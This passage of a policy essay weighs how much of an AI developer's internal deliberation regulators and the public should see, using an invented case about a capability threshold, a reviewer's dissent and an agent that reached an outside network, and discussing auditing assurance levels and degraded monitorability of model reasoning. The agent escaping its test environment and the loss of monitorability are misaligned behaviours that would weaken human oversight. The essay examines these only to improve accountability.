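If the engineers forecast a score of 43, the company's conclusion would still hold, but if they forecast 50, investors would have good reason to feel misled by an unqualified statement that the model was below the threshold. The U.S. Supreme Court expects a company's opinion to fit fairly with what it knows. The Court also said a company can easily comply by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. The developer could write that its engineers had stopped before the score levelled off, and keep their memo private.

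A legislature could require that information directly. Suppose the log records 30 tasks solved after one week, 37 after two and 41 after three. A regulator could see that the score was still rising and order two more weeks of testing, which would provide a measured result in place of the forecast. This works less well if the engineers based their forecast on something outside the log, such as a better hacking tool they had nearly finished.

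### The reviewer's dissent

The reviewer and the executives may agree on all the numbers and score refusals the same way, yet still reasonably disagree about whether the model has crossed a 75% threshold. If the 60 tasks are a random sample of the tasks the company could have set, solving 41 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 79% for the true success rate.

An agency could withhold the dissent, as in *Sierra Club*, and so could a hospital or a developer reporting under SB 53. Under *Omnicare*, the company would probably have to mention an objection from the person it had assigned to make the assessment, but not one from a lone junior colleague. The Court drew partly on an 1884 English judgment, under which a party that knows the facts better than the other side implies, by giving an opinion, that it knows facts that justify it. This fits a developer well, since hardly anyone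 else has read the transcripts.

One compromise would be for the company to disclose that a designated reviewer had disagreed, without handing over the memo. Executives would then have a reason to appoint agreeable reviewers, or to settle disagreements before anyone signed. Even so, the regulator would know to look at the transcripts again, which it might never do if the company reported only the score and the final decision.

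The dissent is easy to classify because it is plainly an opinion, but a regulator may need it. Separating facts from deliberation is therefore more workable than it first appears, though a developer could do it accurately and still withhold information that matters to the regulator.

### Whether the reviewer would still write it

According to the candour argument, the reviewer would have written something milder, or nothing, if they had expected a regulator to read it. The Federal Reserve studies give this some support.

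Exposure could also lead people to record more warnings. Someone who fears blame for a disaster has a reason to put a warning on file without quite believing it, and a regulator who receives hundreds of defensive warnings may ignore a serious one.

The essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, encourages researchers to look for reasons why their model is safe, under pressure to make the company look good. It recommends risk reports that set out the strongest arguments for and against risk. On this view, the kind of document outsiders demand can distort researchers' thinking even if nobody reads their private messages.

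The essay also suggests interviewing relevant employees about the risks and including what they say in the report. The hypothetical reviewer could then tell an interviewer that the threshold had been crossed, and the regulator could learn this without searching the company's chat threads. Employees would presumably be more guarded in an interview, but they could still argue freely among themselves. If that worked, the premise would justify protecting working conversations but not secrecy about what staff believe.

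Even if conversations were protected, people would still have reasons to stay silent. The essay warns that if an outsider compiles the report from inside the company, managers may share less evidence of risk with colleagues in case it makes the company look bad. A facts-only rule could have the same effect, because it requires the company to disclose that evidence.

### What a regulator can do with facts alone

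The best argument that facts are enough is that a competent regulator can form its own opinion. It could use the invented company's facts to rescore the test, notice that the result was still improving, and ask how the agent reached an outside network. It might reach the same conclusion as the reviewer without being told about the review.

The case for disclosing only facts assumes that the facts exist. According to the essay on risk reports, evidence about the most serious risks will probably be sparse, and companies can hide evidence that looks bad or avoid looking for it. A lack of compelling evidence of danger may then seem like permission to go ahead. A regulator limited to facts would have to find the danger in records the developer chose to create, while a duty to justify a release would put the burden on the developer. Requiring specific tests would help, but nobody has a complete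 list of the tests a dangerous model would fail.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls for far more facts to be made public than California requires. Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing safety claims is premature, because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Companies and outside investigators should therefore produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

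Publication would also help developers learn from each other. Cotra reports that researchers already study rival companies' system cards and risk reports for ideas about training and monitoring, but seldom find enough practical detail. Private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists could also contribute, and might strike a different balance between safety and speed because they have less to gain from moving fast. If evaluators had to show their evidence, developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

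Developers often withhold evidence because rivals might learn from it. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative for this reason. Sharing a way to monitor agents is safer than sharing a way to speed up AI research, but the same report may contain both. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will prevent complete openness. The Hugging Face investigators, including Cotra, published an appendix on their methods but left out their prompts and code.

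In the invented case, Cotra's approach would give the transcripts and scoring method to any researcher who wanted to calculate the 47. The engineers' forecast would matter less if outsiders could see the weekly scores. But outsiders couldn't run the extra two weeks of tests unless the developer gave them the model before release.

### Martino Lena's case for public judgment calls

Martino Lena argues that better evidence would still leave a gap, because some safety choices aren't technical. For example, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which means it would rather overstate a model's ability than miss it. Lena considers that choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI didn't distinguish it from a technical one and had no duty to.

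In the same system card, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and committed to accepting no further loss of monitorability. Experiments could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated but not determine how much deterioration was acceptable. Martino Lena makes the same point about adding more outside experts, who would still grade the model against the developer's own standards.

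The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy of the stages in a model's life at which developers can't avoid making value-laden choices. The EU's AI Office would maintain it, and each developer would record its decisions under the relevant entries, along with the principles behind them. The Office could compare companies and ask an outlier for its reasons, but it wouldn't dictate the choices.

This would disclose more of the invented memo than releasing raw evidence would. The developer would have to explain why it treated refusals as failures. It might also have to explain why it stopped after three weeks, since when to stop testing is one of the choices Martino Lena wants to expose. But it wouldn't have to reveal that the reviewer disagreed.

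A company can always find a respectable principle for a decision it made for another reason, and the internal debate may be the only evidence of the real reason. In the United States, a duty to explain could also face a free-speech challenge. But someone who accepts the candour argument could still support the taxonomy, because it requires the company to disclose its official grounds but not who argued for what. Freedom-of-information law already requires something similar of agencies when they make a final decision. The premise that facts are enough is therefore weakest for threshold determinations, where a regulator also needs at least the official reasons.

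### Checking what the company withholds

In hospitals, facts that lawmakers meant to leave unprotected can end up in a protected file. When the US health department wrote rules for the patient-safety privilege, it explained in the Federal Register (2008) that providers would still have to use unprotected information to meet their other reporting duties. It expected the original records to remain available in most cases.

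By 2016 the department was warning that some providers could be misusing the privilege, as Medical Economics reported. Some might be keeping required records only in the protected system and refusing to disclose them. Others might be putting a copy there, destroying the original, and claiming privilege for the copy. An AI developer could do the same with the log of the agent's 40 minutes on an outside network.

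An auditor might catch this, but it would take deep access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which they call AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What auditors do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Spend a few weeks testing, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Gather direct evidence over months | Sophisticated fraud and hidden systems |
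| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with access to internal safety communications | Collusion or compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Add tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. AAL-2 auditors could spot cherry-picked results but would still assume the company wasn't actively deceiving them. The two highest levels weren't yet feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought they might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

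Thorough checking is thus in tension with the candour argument, because auditors could detect most concealment only by reading the internal discussions that a facts-only rule protects. A special master would reduce this tension, but staff would still know that an outsider was reading their discussions.

Auditors can do part of the job more cheaply by sampling logs at random and comparing public documents with their private versions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

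However, assuming the worst can damage the assessor's credibility. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, recalls in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies, initially marked Google down on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. A regulator has a better option than a low score because it can order the company to produce missing records and penalise it for destroying them.

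### A company with an agency's privilege

Unlike a government agency, a developer has no general duty to open its records and doesn't answer to elected politicians. The people debating a release may also own shares that will rise if it goes ahead. It is hard to see why a company should get the protection the government gets for its internal deliberations without taking on the same duties.

Defenders can reply that courts grant the privilege to improve decisions, more than because officials deserve it. A poor decision about a powerful model could harm millions of people, whether the engineers work for the government or a private company. Congress accepted a similar argument for hospitals, including private ones.

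The U.S. Code also ties a hospital's protected evaluation system to reporting to patient safety organisations. Similarly, a developer that wants to protect its debates could reasonably be required to share its logs, its official reasons and the lessons of its failures in return.

Companies also show sensitive papers to outsiders when they have a commercial reason. Brundage and colleagues mention mergers, in which a "clean team" can read confidential files but stays out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Employees apparently still write things down even though a buyer's representatives may one day read their work. Mergers are rare and regulation is continuous, so the comparison is limited, but it makes an absolute refusal to let a regulator's representative read anything look excessive. The case for protecting a company's deliberations is much stronger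 as part of a bargain than as a right modeled on the government's.

### Different access for different readers

A legislature could avoid choosing a single level of secrecy by letting a regulator or an auditor see everything while giving the public only the facts. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) makes a general case for tailoring disclosure to the decisions different readers face. It argues that benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. This seems too pessimistic about a regulator with its own technical staff, but it is a good reason not to expect one report to serve everyone.

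Brundage and colleagues propose a version for frontier developers. Auditors would get incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and could interview staff. The full audit report would go to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions.

That gives the public less than a facts-only rule would. In the invented case, an auditor could read all eight items, except perhaps the lawyer's advice, which a company might withhold to keep its legal privilege. The public might learn only that the auditor agreed the model was below the threshold, and not about the 41, the 47 or the six refusals.

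Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" (not as an insult) because the published conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out. The practice lets an auditor use commercially sensitive information that a company would never publish. But it requires trust in evaluators' judgment, and Cotra wants to make that trust unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues would support it with accredited auditors, a public body to inspect the auditors' work, and arbitration of redaction disputes. They would also have several auditors or audit teams examine the same company at the two highest levels. These safeguards would help against incompetence and bias, but two honest auditors could still disagree about whether the invented model was too dangerous.

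Buck also criticises the proposal for combining the job of generating facts, such as by testing a model, with that of analysing evidence, because the two require different skills. Buck expects that companies will have to report most of the relevant facts themselves. If so, even an auditor with full access would depend heavily on the developer's logs. Rules about what a company must record would then matter as much as rules about who can read those records.

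Tiered access and public evidence can be combined. An auditor could read the forecast and the dissent while the public received the separate counts, the test conditions and the official reasons. Outside researchers could then challenge the auditor's conclusion, and the auditor could investigate problems the published figures didn't reveal. Engineers would have to accept one outside reader, which a strict facts-only rule would not require. Nuclear plant employees apparently stayed candid, but nobody has tested whether these engineers would.
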